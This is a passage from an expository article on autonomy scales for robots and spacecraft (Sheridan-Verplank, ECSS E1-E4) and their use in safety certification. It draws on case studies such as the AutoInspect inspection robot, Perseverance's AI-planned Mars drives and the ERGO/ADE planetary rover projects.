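# Levels of autonomy in robotics and their use in safety certification

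## What a level of autonomy is and what a safety approval decides

A level of autonomy is a grade on an ordered scale of how much a machine does without people. Engineers have made these scales for undersea vehicles, spacecraft, cars, trains, aircraft and surgical robots. Most are short; the European Space Agency's has four levels, E1 to E4. Designers first used the scales to discuss how people and computers should divide the work. Regulators and safety assessors now have to deal with them too, because a machine that acts without a person raises the question of who will notice and correct its mistakes. An assessor who learns that a robot is "level 4" knows something about that division of work, but must still find out whether the robot is safe to use in a particular place.

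### One robot, run in three ways

*AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, 2024) describes the software for a walking robot that inspects industrial plants. The software runs on Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot, and the team has tried it in a mine, a chemical plant, disused nuclear power stations and a fusion reactor.

The simplest way to run such a robot is to steer it by remote control. An operator does this on arriving at a new site, walking the robot around while its laser scanner builds a three-dimensional map.

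Alternatively, the robot can follow a stored route. *Communication Architecture for Autonomous Power-to-X Platforms* (2025) describes a design for a robot dog on offshore energy platforms that would mostly work this way. Staff would set the inspection route in advance as a series of waypoints, and an employee on shore would take over by remote control for special jobs.

Alternatively, the operator can supply only a goal. AutoInspect stores its map as a graph whose nodes are places and whose edges are stretches the robot can walk. When the operator names a node, the software computes the path to it with the lowest total edge weight. If something blocks an edge, the software disables that edge and computes a new path. It can also reorder a list of readings to shorten the walk. The operator still chooses what to inspect, whereas a goal such as "find the leak" would leave that choice to the software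 too.

Automation means that a machine carries out a function that a person could otherwise perform. All three ways of running the robot involve some automation, since the machine places its own feet even when a person steers it by hand. Autonomy is a system's ability to pursue its goals without outside control, for a stated task and period. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy in nearly the same way and distinguishes it from automation, which autonomous systems often use as a building block, and from artificial intelligence, whose methods they may or may not use. A robot on a stored route is highly automated because it does all the walking and measuring, but its autonomy is limited because a person decided beforehand where it would go.

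Whether control comes from outside a system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. NASA allows people inside it, so a spacecraft whose crew manages without help from Earth can count as autonomous even if the crew does much of the work by hand. Definitions also differ in how much outside control they allow. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop with British regulators, quotes a looser definition, under which an autonomous system decides and acts "without full, direct human control". A robot whose supervisor can overrule it at any moment meets this definition but might well not meet NASA's.

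Authority, by contrast, is the right to decide or act, including the right to approve, veto, stop or take back control. A robot may be able to plan its path and still have to wait for someone's consent. Conversely, a simple check that needs very little intelligence can override the person in charge. When AutoInspect's battery runs low, the software blocks every mission, including one that an operator has just requested, and sends the robot to the nearest charging station.

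### Four questions about authority

For any action of the machine, an assessor needs to know:

- who chooses it
- who must approve it before it happens
- who can stop it in time
- who must act when it fails

When an operator steers the robot by hand, that one person is the answer to all four questions, at least while the radio link holds. When the robot follows a stored route, the person who saved the schedule chose and approved its movements in advance, and may have left by the time it sets off. When the robot is given a goal, the operator approves the errand, but the software chooses the path without anyone approving it.

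Whether an operator can stop the robot is harder to establish, because it depends on things that have little to do with how the robot plans. AutoInspect's operators can interrupt a mission from their screen. But the software runs entirely on the robot and needs a network only to receive commands, and Staniaszek and colleagues point out that a site needs full network coverage only if someone wants to monitor the robot constantly. Where there is no signal, operators cannot send a stop command even though they are authorised to. They also need time to act. One case study at the British workshop was a firefighting drone that detects a fire, flies to it and sprays it without human intervention, though a ground station can stop or override it. How useful that is depends on how many seconds pass between detection and spraying, and on whether anyone is watching during them.

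Designers usually give the machine its own first response to a failure, called a fallback. The workshop's underwater robots return to the surface after a fault, and the drone flies home or lands when its battery reaches a critical threshold. AutoInspect either goes on to the next task or abandons the mission, depending on how the operators have configured it. After that, people have to act, and Staniaszek and colleagues counted how often they did. At the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor in Oxfordshire, people intervened six times in 35 days, not counting minor matters such as editing the map. The team reports a mean of 140 calendar hours between interventions. The robot spent only 19.5 hours on its missions, so people intervened about once every three and a quarter hours of work. Five of the six interventions were restarts of the whole system, needed because the program that connected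 operators to the robot occasionally shut everything down when someone reconnected. An assessor who was counting on a supervisor for safety would want to know that the supervisor's connection caused most of the interventions.

Operator and machine can also conflict over who is in charge, as when the battery monitor blocks a mission the operator has ordered. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) reports an experiment in which a conflict of this general kind narrowed operators' attention and made them persist in what they were doing. An operator's right to take over is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

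### The ten-level scale of 1978

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls remotely from the surface. Their ten levels are paraphrased below.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
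| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has fully worked out | Every decision |
| 2 | Works out the options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Following the suggestion or ignoring it |
| 4 | Selects an action | Deciding whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in plenty of time | A veto |
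| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | A report afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only on request | A report, for those who ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it judges that the person should know | A report, at the computer's discretion |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and reports on the same terms as at level 9 | A report, at the computer's discretion |

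In the lower half of the scale, each step gives the computer more of the decision-making. From level 5 upwards, the computer always selects the action. At level 5 it needs the operator's approval to act, so nothing happens if the operator is distracted. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action, and level 7 removes the veto. Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the computer the same work and the same freedom, and differ only in what the computer tells the person about it. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to start.

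The upper part of the scale deals with approval, veto and information, and it covers three of the four questions about authority reasonably well. It doesn't cover the fourth, because no level specifies who must act when the computer fails, or how quickly. Level 6 does require "plenty of time" for a veto, but how many seconds that means depends on the machine and the person.

The scale was written for undersea work, but Luckcuck (2021) observes in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that its wording is rather neutral, which may be why it has been easy to borrow. He also warns that levels from one setting may not map clearly onto another and that no framework has been universally adopted, so anyone who quotes a level should name its scale. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than he had expected.

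AutoInspect is difficult to place on the scale because it can operate at several levels within the same minute. The choice of inspection points is near level 1, because operators mark them by hand. Walking around an obstacle is at about level 7, because the robot changes its path without operator approval and its progress appears on the operator's screen. The battery monitor is close to level 10, because it determines on its own when the robot goes to charge.

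### Four functions, and what a single number loses

Sheridan took part in the best-known repair. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed that designers should first ask what kind of function they are automating and only then how far. They distinguished four functions, which follow the order in which a person would deal with a task:

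- acquiring information, such as scanning a room or reading a gauge
- analysing it, for instance working out that a pipe is hotter than last week
- selecting a decision
- carrying the decision out

Each function has its own level, from low to high, so a system has a profile of four levels. The authors meant the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. They cared about this choice because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

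AutoInspect's level of autonomy differs from one function to the next. It acquires information with almost no help, taking photographs, temperatures and gamma-ray spectra on a schedule. Its analysis is partly automated, with a program that compares the maps from successive missions and picks out objects that have moved. The operators alone decide what to do about a moved object. Walking belongs to the last function, and the robot does it without help.

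Suppose that two robots look for leaks. The first gathers readings and recognises a leak by itself, then a person decides what to do and works the controls. With the second, a person studies the camera pictures and judges where the leak is, then the robot selects a valve and closes it. The first robot's profile is high, high, low, low, and the second's is low, low, high, high. A single overall grade for each profile will put both robots in the middle of the scale. Yet an assessor would worry that the first robot might miss a leak and that the second might close the wrong valve, and would want different tests for each.

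Averaging levels into an overall grade also has no basis, because the result depends on the numbers chosen to label the levels. The scale gives only an order. Level 4 is above level 2, but the scale doesn't show by how much. Suppose robot P scores 4 and 1 on two functions and robot Q scores 3 and 3. Their means are 2.5 and 3, so Q ranks higher. Relabelling the top level as 10 instead of 4 keeps the levels in the same order and changes nothing about either robot, but P now averages 5.5 and ranks above Q, which still averages 3.

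Single steps on the scale also differ in how much they affect safety. An inattentive operator who is harmless at level 5 of the 1978 scale becomes dangerous at level 6, while moving from level 8 to level 9 changes who decides whether the operator gets a report. An ordered scale does support comparisons on a single function, such as whether one robot has more freedom than another in choosing its path. These comparisons are often useful, and a profile of four grades still allows them.

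### What a safety approval decides

A safety approval applies to a specific use of a specific machine, defined by the job, the place and the people around it. Approval schemes differ in detail, but their reasoning usually follows the same steps, which a flight of stairs can illustrate.

When Spot climbs stairs, the hazard, meaning the situation that could lead to harm, is that it falls onto someone below. Severity is how bad the harm would be, in this case broken bones or worse. Exposure is how often, or for how long, people are in a position to be hurt. During a 49-day trial at a robotics test facility, AutoInspect's robot moved for 13 hours, about one per cent of the time, and only part of that could have overlapped with someone being on the stairs. If the site locks the stairwell during missions, exposure drops close to zero, but severity doesn't change.

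Severity and exposure determine the required integrity level, which is the grade of reliability or rigour a function needs, given the risk if it fails. Once the site relies on the locked stairwell to control the risk, the lock needs the high grade and the path planner can have a lower one. Integrity levels and autonomy levels are both small whole numbers, but some integrity levels are based on a measured quantity. In IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety functions, each step up the four levels cuts the permitted rate of dangerous failures by a factor of ten, so level 4 is about a hundred times as strict as level 2. Autonomy levels cannot be compared by ratio in this way.

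These steps did not use the robot's level of autonomy directly, but the level can affect the hazards and the risk. A robot that chooses its own path may reach stairs that a stored route would have avoided, which adds a hazard. A supervisor may reduce the risk if evidence shows that they can stop the robot in time. The same robot at the same level would need different safeguards in a locked hall than in a corridor full of maintenance workers.

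The developer then has to show that the machine meets the requirement, usually with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Abeywickrama and colleagues use the broader term assurance case, which can also cover properties such as security. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product meets stated requirements. It can be based on a safety case, on tests against a standard, or on both.

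At a workshop in Manchester in September 2024, British assessors described what they would look for in an inspection robot. The speakers came from six bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Civil Aviation Authority. They wanted a systematic hazard analysis from early in the design, tests both in simulation and on the real machine, and a safety case covering both normal operation and fallback modes. They also wanted proof that the safety system is independent of the AI, guarantees that human operators can intervene when needed, and measures against foreseeable misuse. They said the amount of evidence should match the complexity of the robot's function. The workshop report does not attribute these points to particular regulators, and they are not binding, but they are a fair guide to what assessors ask for.

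Two of the assessors' demands are in tension. They want evidence that an operator can step in, but they also want safety mechanisms that account for the absence of human oversight. The group that discussed a nuclear inspection robot went furthest, saying the safety case must specify how the system handles failures without human intervention. Both demands make sense when authority is considered separately for each function, because the operator may be the right person to call off a mission but far too slow to prevent a collision.

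The workshop report mentions levels in only two places. Its definitions include one sentence on the 1978 scale, and in a list of difficulties, participants mention the need to identify the level of automation "for each system function" and the training that goes with it. Parasuraman and colleagues also assign levels by function rather than giving the robot a single grade.

An approval also comes with conditions of use. The safety argument in the workshop's nuclear example assumed a detailed map of the inspection points, a charging station outside the inspection room, and radiation that stays stable once the robot is inside. If somebody moves the charger into the room, the safety case needs to be reviewed, even though the robot's level of autonomy has not changed.

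How much an assessor can learn by inspecting a machine depends on how it is built. Luckcuck distinguishes software that works from explicit rules and statements, which people can read and check mathematically, from neural networks and other methods that learn from data, whose decisions are much harder to verify. Two robots could have the same level on every function in the four-part model, but if one plans with rules and the other with a neural network, their developers would need to do very different work to convince a regulator. In a thesis on driving shared between a person and an automated system, Monkhouse tried a single method of hazard analysis on vehicle features ranging from driver assistance to a highly automated vehicle. She considers the result a proof of concept that working engineers still need to test. In her case studies, the level of automation describes the system, and the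 analysis has to identify the hazards.

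## The European Space Agency's four levels, E1 to E4

The levels E1 to E4 come from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which the European Space Agency (ESA), national space agencies and European industry associations jointly write common standards. ESA publishes the standards and hosts the ECSS secretariat at its technical centre in the Netherlands.

The current version of the levels is in ECSS's *Space segment operability* (ECSS-E-ST-70-11C Rev.1, 15 October 2025). The standard covers what an uncrewed spacecraft must offer the people who operate it from Earth. Each mission tailors the standard by selecting the requirements it needs and adding its own. ECSS defines on-board autonomy as the capability to manage normal operations or contingencies "without ground segment intervention for a given period of time". The ground segment is the people and computers on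 Earth that operate the spacecraft, and all outside control comes from them because there is no crew on board.

### One photograph at four levels

The scale grades how a spacecraft carries out its normal, planned work. The standard's table is paraphrased here in full.

| Level | How the mission runs | Functions that ECSS lists |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The ground controls the spacecraft, which can do a little for its own safety | Real-time control of normal operations; stored commands for safety issues only |
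| E2 | The spacecraft carries out a plan that the ground made in advance | A scheduler on board that stores commands for later |
| E3 | The spacecraft adapts its operations to what happens | Actions triggered by events; control procedures stored on board |
| E4 | The spacecraft works towards goals | Re-planning of the mission to meet the goals |

Suppose that a satellite in orbit around the Earth has to photograph a volcano.

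At E1 the operators take the picture live and make all the decisions about it. They send a command to turn the satellite, check the data that come back, switch on the camera and release the shutter. They can do this only while the satellite is in radio contact, so the volcano must come into view during that time. The only commands stored on board are for safety, such as one that closes the camera cover after ten minutes in case the link fails.

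At E2 the operators work out beforehand when the satellite will pass over the volcano and send up a list of timed commands: turn at 10:42, switch the camera on at 10:44, take a picture at 10:45. The satellite stores the list and carries out each command at its set time, with or without radio contact. It takes the picture at 10:45 even if cloud is covering the volcano.

At E3 the operators send up a procedure and the event that should start it. For example, they might tell the satellite to turn towards a hot spot and take ten short exposures if its heat sensor reads above a certain value. The satellite now determines whether and when to take pictures, but people wrote both the condition and the response. ECSS requires that these procedures be able to send any command and read any engineering measurement that the ground could.

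At E4 the operators send up a goal, such as a cloud-free picture of the crater by Friday, perhaps with a limit on how much power to use. Onboard software chooses the pass, works out the turns and fits them around other requests. If the first pass is cloudy, the software plans a later one. The operators may not know in advance exactly when the satellite will turn.

The table gives the least detail about E4, listing only one function, "Goal-oriented mission re-planning". It doesn't specify how broad a goal may be, how far ahead the software may plan, or whether anyone must approve the plan before the spacecraft carries it out. E4 therefore covers both a satellite that picks the better of two passes and one that works out for itself which volcanoes are worth watching. Several authors have proposed dividing the level more finely for this reason. The border with E3 is also vague, because a stored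 procedure with enough branches can look much like a planner.

The table also contains no requirements. ECSS standards use "shall" for every requirement and "can" for descriptions, and ECSS introduces the table by writing only that the levels "can be identified", so a spacecraft can't comply with the table or violate it. Just below the table, ECSS refers to the clauses that set requirements for the scheduler, control procedures and event-triggered actions, which are the functions of E2 and E3. It refers to no such clause for E4's goal-oriented re-planning, so a customer who asks for "an E4 spacecraft" still has to write the requirements for the planner.

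### Separate grades for data and faults

The four levels have been in ECSS's *Space segment operability* since its first edition (2005). The second edition (2008) made only editorial changes and renumbered the requirements. The 2025 edition revised the requirements extensively, drawing on the experience of European operators, but changed little more than one term in the table of E-levels. Commands that had been "time-tagged" or "time-based" became "deferred", which ECSS defines as stored on board for release at a later time or position. A satellite can now take a picture on reaching a point in its orbit, instead of at a set time, and still be at E2. The entry for E4 has the same wording in all three editions. This stability makes it easier to compare old projects with new ones, but it also means that the definition of E4 does not reflect two decades of work on planning software.

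All three editions grade data storage on a separate scale. At D1 the spacecraft can store essential data, such as reports of on-board events, after a failure or an interruption on the ground. At D2 it can store all its data, including scientific data, so it doesn't depend on the ground being available. The two scales are related in practice, because a satellite that takes a picture out of radio contact, as E2 allows, has to keep it until the next contact and so needs more than a store for essential operational data.

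The 2005 and 2008 editions had a third scale, for fault management, meaning the functions that detect, isolate and recover from failures. (In both editions, all three tables are titled "Mission execution autonomy levels".) At F1, a spacecraft that detects a failure reports it, isolates the faulty equipment and puts itself in a safe state. At F2, it also rearranges its equipment and resumes normal work.

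The F-level could matter more than the E-level. If the computer controlling the camera fails on the morning of the volcano pass, a satellite at E4 and F1 puts itself in a safe state and waits for its operators, and its planner is no help. A satellite at E2 and F2 needs its operators less urgently, because it switches to the backup computer and takes the picture at 10:45 as instructed.

The 2025 edition has no F-levels, and its change log doesn't mention their removal. Most of their content is now in numerical requirements. The spacecraft must be able to continue normal operations without ground contact for a period that each mission sets, even if a failure occurs that it is designed to work through. After a failure from which it can't recover alone, it must survive for a second period in safe mode, a stable state that keeps it alive and in contact until the ground restores operations. For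 deep-space missions, ECSS gives ten days plus the longest solar conjunction as a typical value for the first period and a recommended minimum for the second. During a solar conjunction, the Sun lies between the Earth and the spacecraft and disrupts the radio link.

These numbers are more useful to an assessor than a grade, because engineers can test whether a spacecraft lasts for the required number of days. The numbers can also rule out a level, even though the table itself sets no requirements. An E1 spacecraft needs live control for its normal work, so it couldn't run for ten days without contact. A mission that wanted an E1 spacecraft would have to set the period close to zero or drop the requirement.

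### Who may override, switch off and restore

The requirements also govern authority over the spacecraft, and they are the same at every E-level. The main rule in the 2005 and 2008 editions was a single sentence requiring that the ground be able to override any autonomous function on board. The 2008 edition included a guide to what a mission would risk by omitting each requirement, and for this one it listed the safety of the spacecraft. The guide had no entry for the E-levels because they imposed no requirements.

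The 2025 edition instead requires that the ground be able to enable and disable each individual autonomous function, whether it belongs to routine work or to fault management. Overriding a function cancels or replaces what it is doing, whereas disabling it prevents it from acting from then on. If an operator sees the satellite turning towards the wrong volcano, disabling the planner will prevent another bad plan, but the rule doesn't specify whether the present turn stops. The new rule is easier to check, because engineers can list the functions and try the switch for each one. ECSS adds that in normal modes, a function that the ground has disabled must stay off until the ground enables it again.

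ECSS requires the spacecraft to have mechanisms to avoid or recover from conflicts between its own actions and commands scheduled by the ground, but leaves each mission to decide which should take priority.

Once the change to safe mode has begun, it must run to the end unless the ground interrupts it with high-priority commands that go straight to the hardware. Operators can disable automatic entry into safe mode beforehand, but ECSS describes this as a last resort and requires protection against doing it by accident, such as requiring two separate commands. The spacecraft must also refuse any mode change that its designers have forbidden, but the ground must be able to force one. ECSS warns in a note that doing so voids the spacecraft safety requirements, and adds that operators might need to do it to shut the spacecraft down at the end of its life.

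The spacecraft enters safe mode by itself, but ECSS requires that recovery from safe mode take place "under ground control". Once the ground has given the order, the spacecraft must complete the return to normal operations without further help. The two earlier editions had the same rule for what they called survival mode. In the 2025 edition, survival mode is a more serious state, without permanent radio contact, for a spacecraft that can't reach safe mode. From there the spacecraft may return automatically to safe mode, where the ground can reliably reach it, and it keeps trying unless the ground has disabled automatic recovery.

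These rules specify fairly fully who must act when something fails. A fault that one layer of the spacecraft can't handle passes to the next, and the ground is the highest layer. The standard also covers response times for failures, which the ten-level scale of 1978 did not. No design may require the ground to react in less than a set number of hours, and each mission sets one value for ordinary phases and another for critical ones. Under ECSS, the on-board software must also report every significant action it takes, at E4 as much as at E2, whereas on the 1978 scale reporting varies with the level.

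The power to switch off protections can itself create risk. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from NASA's Mars rover Perseverance, which operates under NASA's rules, not those of ECSS. The rover measures its own movement by comparing successive pictures, a method that normally succeeds 99.83 per cent of the time. On a 75-metre stretch of nearly featureless ground, it failed often enough to halt two drives in late 2024. For the third drive, on 3 December, the planners on Earth disabled the standard protection and required the measurement to work only once every 20 metres. They relied on the firmness of the ground and on a design specification that the rover can free itself even after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress. The failures continued for the first 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more features. The planners had good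 reasons, but over those 26 metres the rover's safety depended more on their judgement and the designers' figure than on the usual automatic check.

### How ECSS decides which software is critical

The ECSS equivalent of an integrity level is the criticality category. According to a summary of the method by Ansys, which sells engineering software, the ECSS standards on safety and dependability define four categories of severity, from catastrophic down to minor or negligible. Engineers identify the hazardous events that a function could cause, and the severity of those events determines the function's criticality category. ECSS's *Software product assurance* (2025) sets the requirements for the software itself, and ECSS counts software in categories A, B and C as critical.

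This method does not use the E-level as an input. For example, the volcano satellite might have an E4 planner that can only choose which volcano to photograph next, while other software turns the satellite and checks that each turn is safe. If the planner fails, the operators lose some pictures. The satellite might also have an E2 scheduler that fires the engine at times set by operators on the ground. If it fires the engine at the wrong moment, they could lose the satellite. The scheduler would then belong in a stricter category than the planner, even though it is two levels lower in autonomy.

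A higher level can still affect criticality indirectly. If the designers let the planner turn the satellite by itself and remove the separate check, a bad plan could ruin the camera by pointing it at the Sun. The planner's category should then go up because it can do more damage, even though its level remains E4.

ESA has considered whether the existing method is good enough for such software. ESA's *Software product assurance for autonomous on-board software* summarises a study, now closed, with the Spanish company GMV as main contractor. The study started from the concern that autonomous software could affect many current requirements, including criticality analysis, and that checking it would probably need new statistical methods. It aimed to produce, among other things, a method of criticality analysis for autonomous software and example requirements for the next revision of the software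 standard. A revision came out on 30 April 2025. The list of main changes in ECSS (2025) includes the results of a task force on classifying software criticality and several updates to the annex on the subject, but doesn't mention autonomous software. It is unclear how much of the study went into the revision.

The software standards are broader than the table of E-levels in one respect, because they cover software in the ground segment as well as on the spacecraft, along with supporting tools that affect the quality of the product. This matters when a mission's most capable software runs on Earth.

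### The AI-planned drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and then 246 metres along routes that an AI model had planned. In *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, calls them the first such drives on another world. NASA doesn't grade the rover on the ECSS scale, but the drives are a good test of what the scale measures.

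E1 is impossible for a rover on Mars because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, so nobody can steer the rover live. For 28 years, human planners have studied images of the terrain and sketched a route as a series of waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart. The planners send the route to the rover and learn how the drive went only afterwards.

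For the two drives in December, the planning went as follows:

- JPL's engineers gave Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, data and experience from years of driving the rover.
- Claude studied pictures taken from orbit, along with data on the slope of the ground, and identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples.
- It built a path out of ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It then wrote the commands in the rover's own command language.
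- The engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions.
- They reviewed the route, made small changes and sent it to Mars.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the changes. The engineers divided the route more finely in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side, because ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the ripples more clearly. People could and did change the plan before it left Earth, so the description in JPL's announcement of the AI creating the route "without the input of human route planners" applies at most to the first draft.

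On board, the drives worked much as others do. Perseverance's AutoNav system takes pictures as the rover moves, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and plots a course from one waypoint to the next. JPL's animation of the drive on 10 December shows the alternative paths the rover evaluated. In ECSS terms, the stored list of waypoints is E2. Steering around a rock is closest to E3, although someone could argue that "reach the next waypoint" is a small goal and therefore E4. Under either reading, the rover's E-level did not change in December, because the ECSS table covers what the spacecraft does on board and the AI model took over a job that people had been doing on Earth.

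The share of the driving that AutoNav does is also hard to measure. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover has used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90 per cent of its total distance. Maimone and colleagues also put autonomous driving at over 90 per cent, but their breakdown by driving mode, which runs to 11 December 2025, shows that the rover covered about 75 per cent of the distance in the mode in which it finds its own way around hazards. For another 23 per cent, it followed the path sent from Earth and ignored any image processing that was running. The gap probably arises because on some drives the rover examined the ground but was not free to act on what it found. For an assessor, the 75 per cent figure is the better measure of how often the rover chooses its path. Even in the freer mode, the rover must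 stay out of zones that human planners have forbidden.

The drives did not change the level, but a machine now proposes the route, which changes the answer to one of the questions about authority. People still approve the route, so safety depends on how well they check it. There are some reasons for confidence in that check. JPL uses the same simulation every day for routes drawn by people, and the reviewers had pictures that the AI model lacked, so they could catch mistakes it could not detect. But two successful drives and a few small corrections are very little evidence of how often the reviewers would catch a serious error. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time. An assessor would want to know whether the saving comes only from drawing the route or also from spending less time reviewing it.

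A bad route can end a mission. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out. If a European mission used an AI planner on the ground in the same way, its E-level would stay the same. The rules on software criticality would be more useful, because they cover ground software and are based on the harm an error could do.

Perseverance has also changed in a way that the ECSS scale does record. For more than two years after it landed, the rover carried out its activities at times the ground team had fixed in advance, much as at E2. According to Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, this ended on 5 October 2023, when the mission began to use planning software on the rover itself. The software adjusts the schedule as the work proceeds, according to conditions on Mars and how long each activity actually takes.

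JPL hopes eventually to put newer AI models on its rovers as well. If Claude's route planning ran on the rover, the E-level would go up even if the routes were identical. The engineers would also have to give up their review or have the rover wait for it. With a signal delay of about twenty minutes each way, waiting would keep the rover still for about forty minutes before every drive, plus the time the engineers needed to review the plan.

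## Robots and spacecraft that plan towards goals

ECSS describes E4 in a single line, so an example makes the level easier to understand. Two projects funded by the European Union built a machine that operates at E4. The first, ERGO (European Robotic Goal-Oriented Autonomous Controller), developed software that lets operators command a rover or a robotic arm by sending it goals. Its successor, ADE (Autonomous Decision Making in Very Long Traverses), reused and improved the software. Both projects tested it on SherpaTT, a four-wheeled rover of about 150 kilograms that raises and lowers its wheels to suit the ground.

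### From a goal to a movement

*The ERGO framework and its use in planetary/orbital scenarios* (Ocón, Colmenero and colleagues, 2018) describes how operators send a rover a file of goals, such as collecting a soil sample from a distant hollow. The rover accepts the whole file or none of it, so a damaged file can't leave it with only some of its goals.

The rover's onboard planner, Stellar, searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the rover's present state to one in which it has the sample. Stellar has a list of each action's conditions and effects. For example, the arm can pick up soil only if the rover is next to it, and afterwards the gripper is full. Stellar computes the state that each currently possible action would produce and continues the search from there. The number of sequences grows quickly, so it estimates how far each state is from the goal by solving an easier problem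 in which no action undoes the effect of another. It gets durations and energy use from other programs, such as the one that controls the arm. The result is a plan with a time for each action.

The program that carries out plans, called an executive, then sends each action to the software that controls the wheels and arm. It also compares the sensor readings with the plan. If the rover hasn't reached a certain place by the planned time, Stellar makes a new plan for the remaining goals.

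Meanwhile, a science detector examines pictures from the rover's camera. It finds regions that stand out, classifies them and turns some into new goals. For instance, an unusual rock in a wide-angle picture can lead to a request for a close-up. If Stellar can fit the close-up in with all the pending goals, the rover takes it.

A separate fault management component can interrupt the robot's operation and bring it to a safe state, for example when the arm meets too much resistance. The team checked this component by running many simulations of a model and estimating the probability that it met its requirements, which they expected to be around 100 per cent.

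At E4, people choose some of the goals and the detector generates others, which nobody approves individually. The closest thing to approval is a confidence threshold that experts set for the detector beforehand. *Testing Autonomous Robots*, by Ocón, Colmenero and colleagues, describes desert tests near Erfoud in Morocco in which 11.7 per cent of the detector's goals were false alarms at a threshold of 0.8, and 27.2 per cent at 0.6. False alarms used up time because the rover could stand still for long periods while it kept replanning. Changing the threshold would therefore change how the rover spends its time, but not its E-level.

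### The same rover at E1, E2 and E3

In ERGO, the E-level is a setting that operators can change by command while the system is running. The planner and the science detector are active only at E4. In Morocco, the software ran at all four levels on the same rover, SherpaTT. Calling SherpaTT "an E4 rover" therefore describes its highest available setting, which may not be the one in use.

The designers wanted the lower settings because planning has to be off during maintenance and in critical situations. The system can also lower its own level if a component fails or the planner finds no solution, as it did in laboratory tests in which a robotic arm replaced modules on a mock satellite. Lowering the level this way returns decisions to people when something has already gone wrong, so a safety case for E4 must also show that operators will be in contact and ready to work at a lower level. Until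 they respond, the robot's safety depends on fault management.

People involved in the same project can describe one drive in ways that suggest different levels. In its closing announcement, the ERGO project described a 1.4-kilometre drive in Morocco as "fully autonomous (goal oriented)". The drive took eight hours and began with the goal of collecting a distant soil sample. In their account of the field tests, Ocón and colleagues list the long drive separately from the E4 tests and write that the rover can make it when operators send up an on-board procedure, which is a feature of E3. Both descriptions are understandable, because the guidance software finds a path around obstacles whether the rover receives a goal or a procedure.

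### Fast plans, few finished goals

ADE's planner had ten seconds to produce each plan. Ocón, Dragomir and colleagues report in *Autonomous Decision Making* that it took 0.23 seconds on average and exceeded the limit once. The average in ERGO's Moroccan tests was 9.07 seconds, about forty times as long, though the tasks differed.

The driving also went fairly well. At Wulsbüttel in Germany, SherpaTT covered 486 metres in 2.86 hours, detecting 22 hazards and replanning its route 11 times. It was moving for 65 per cent of that time. Its position estimate was off by about two metres, or 0.4 per cent of the distance, within the permitted 1.5 per cent. But the rover failed a separate test that required it to drive a kilometre in six hours, which Ocón and colleagues attributed to problems with the environment and system stability. Even at the average speed of the successful drive, a kilometre would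 have taken 5.9 hours, leaving almost no room for delay.

The results for whole goals were much weaker. The system achieved 10 of its 111 goals, or 9 per cent. Those 111 included 44 events of interest that the detector had found in 78 images. Ocón and colleagues instead report success rates of roughly 15 per cent overall, 36 per cent without the science detector and 0.09 per cent with only the detector. The last figure can't be right, because a single success in 111 would be 0.9 per cent. It may be a slip for the fraction 0.09, which is 9 per cent, but that is the rate for all 111 goals. Ocón and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 15 per cent, though it matches 10 out of 67, the number of goals left after subtracting the detector's 44.

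A low share of finished goals doesn't mean that the rover was dangerous, because some of the tests deliberately gave the planner more goals than it could fit in, to see whether it would choose a good subset. The published figures don't separate goals that the planner dropped for lack of time from goals that the rover attempted and failed. Still, nobody could have predicted the result from the autonomy level. In Morocco the same rover, also at E4 but with an earlier version of the software, achieved 10 goals, or 41 per cent. E4 means only that the machine draws up the plan, so its reliability has to be judged from test results.

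ADE also tried its software on a second robot, Foxizirc, which is meant for dismantling nuclear plants. Red cards stood in for radiation, and the robot used a camera to estimate the level from how red they were. It worked in all four modes and found the hot spots accurately. This is good evidence that the planning works, but it doesn't show how the robot would perform with a real radiation sensor.

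Goals also make testing harder. ADE's *Autonomy in Space Systems* explains that nobody can know beforehand exactly which low-level commands a goal will produce, and calls for new verification methods. The project's ground station lets operators compute, modify and validate a plan before the rover runs it. This restores some human approval, but only for the first plan, because nobody reviews the new plans the rover makes on its own.

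### Whether E4 has flown in space

Two American spacecraft are the main counterexamples to a 2022 claim by Ocón, Dragomir and colleagues that no space mission had yet used E4. The claim is surprising because Ocón's 2018 paper on ERGO had already reported successful on-board planning in orbital missions.

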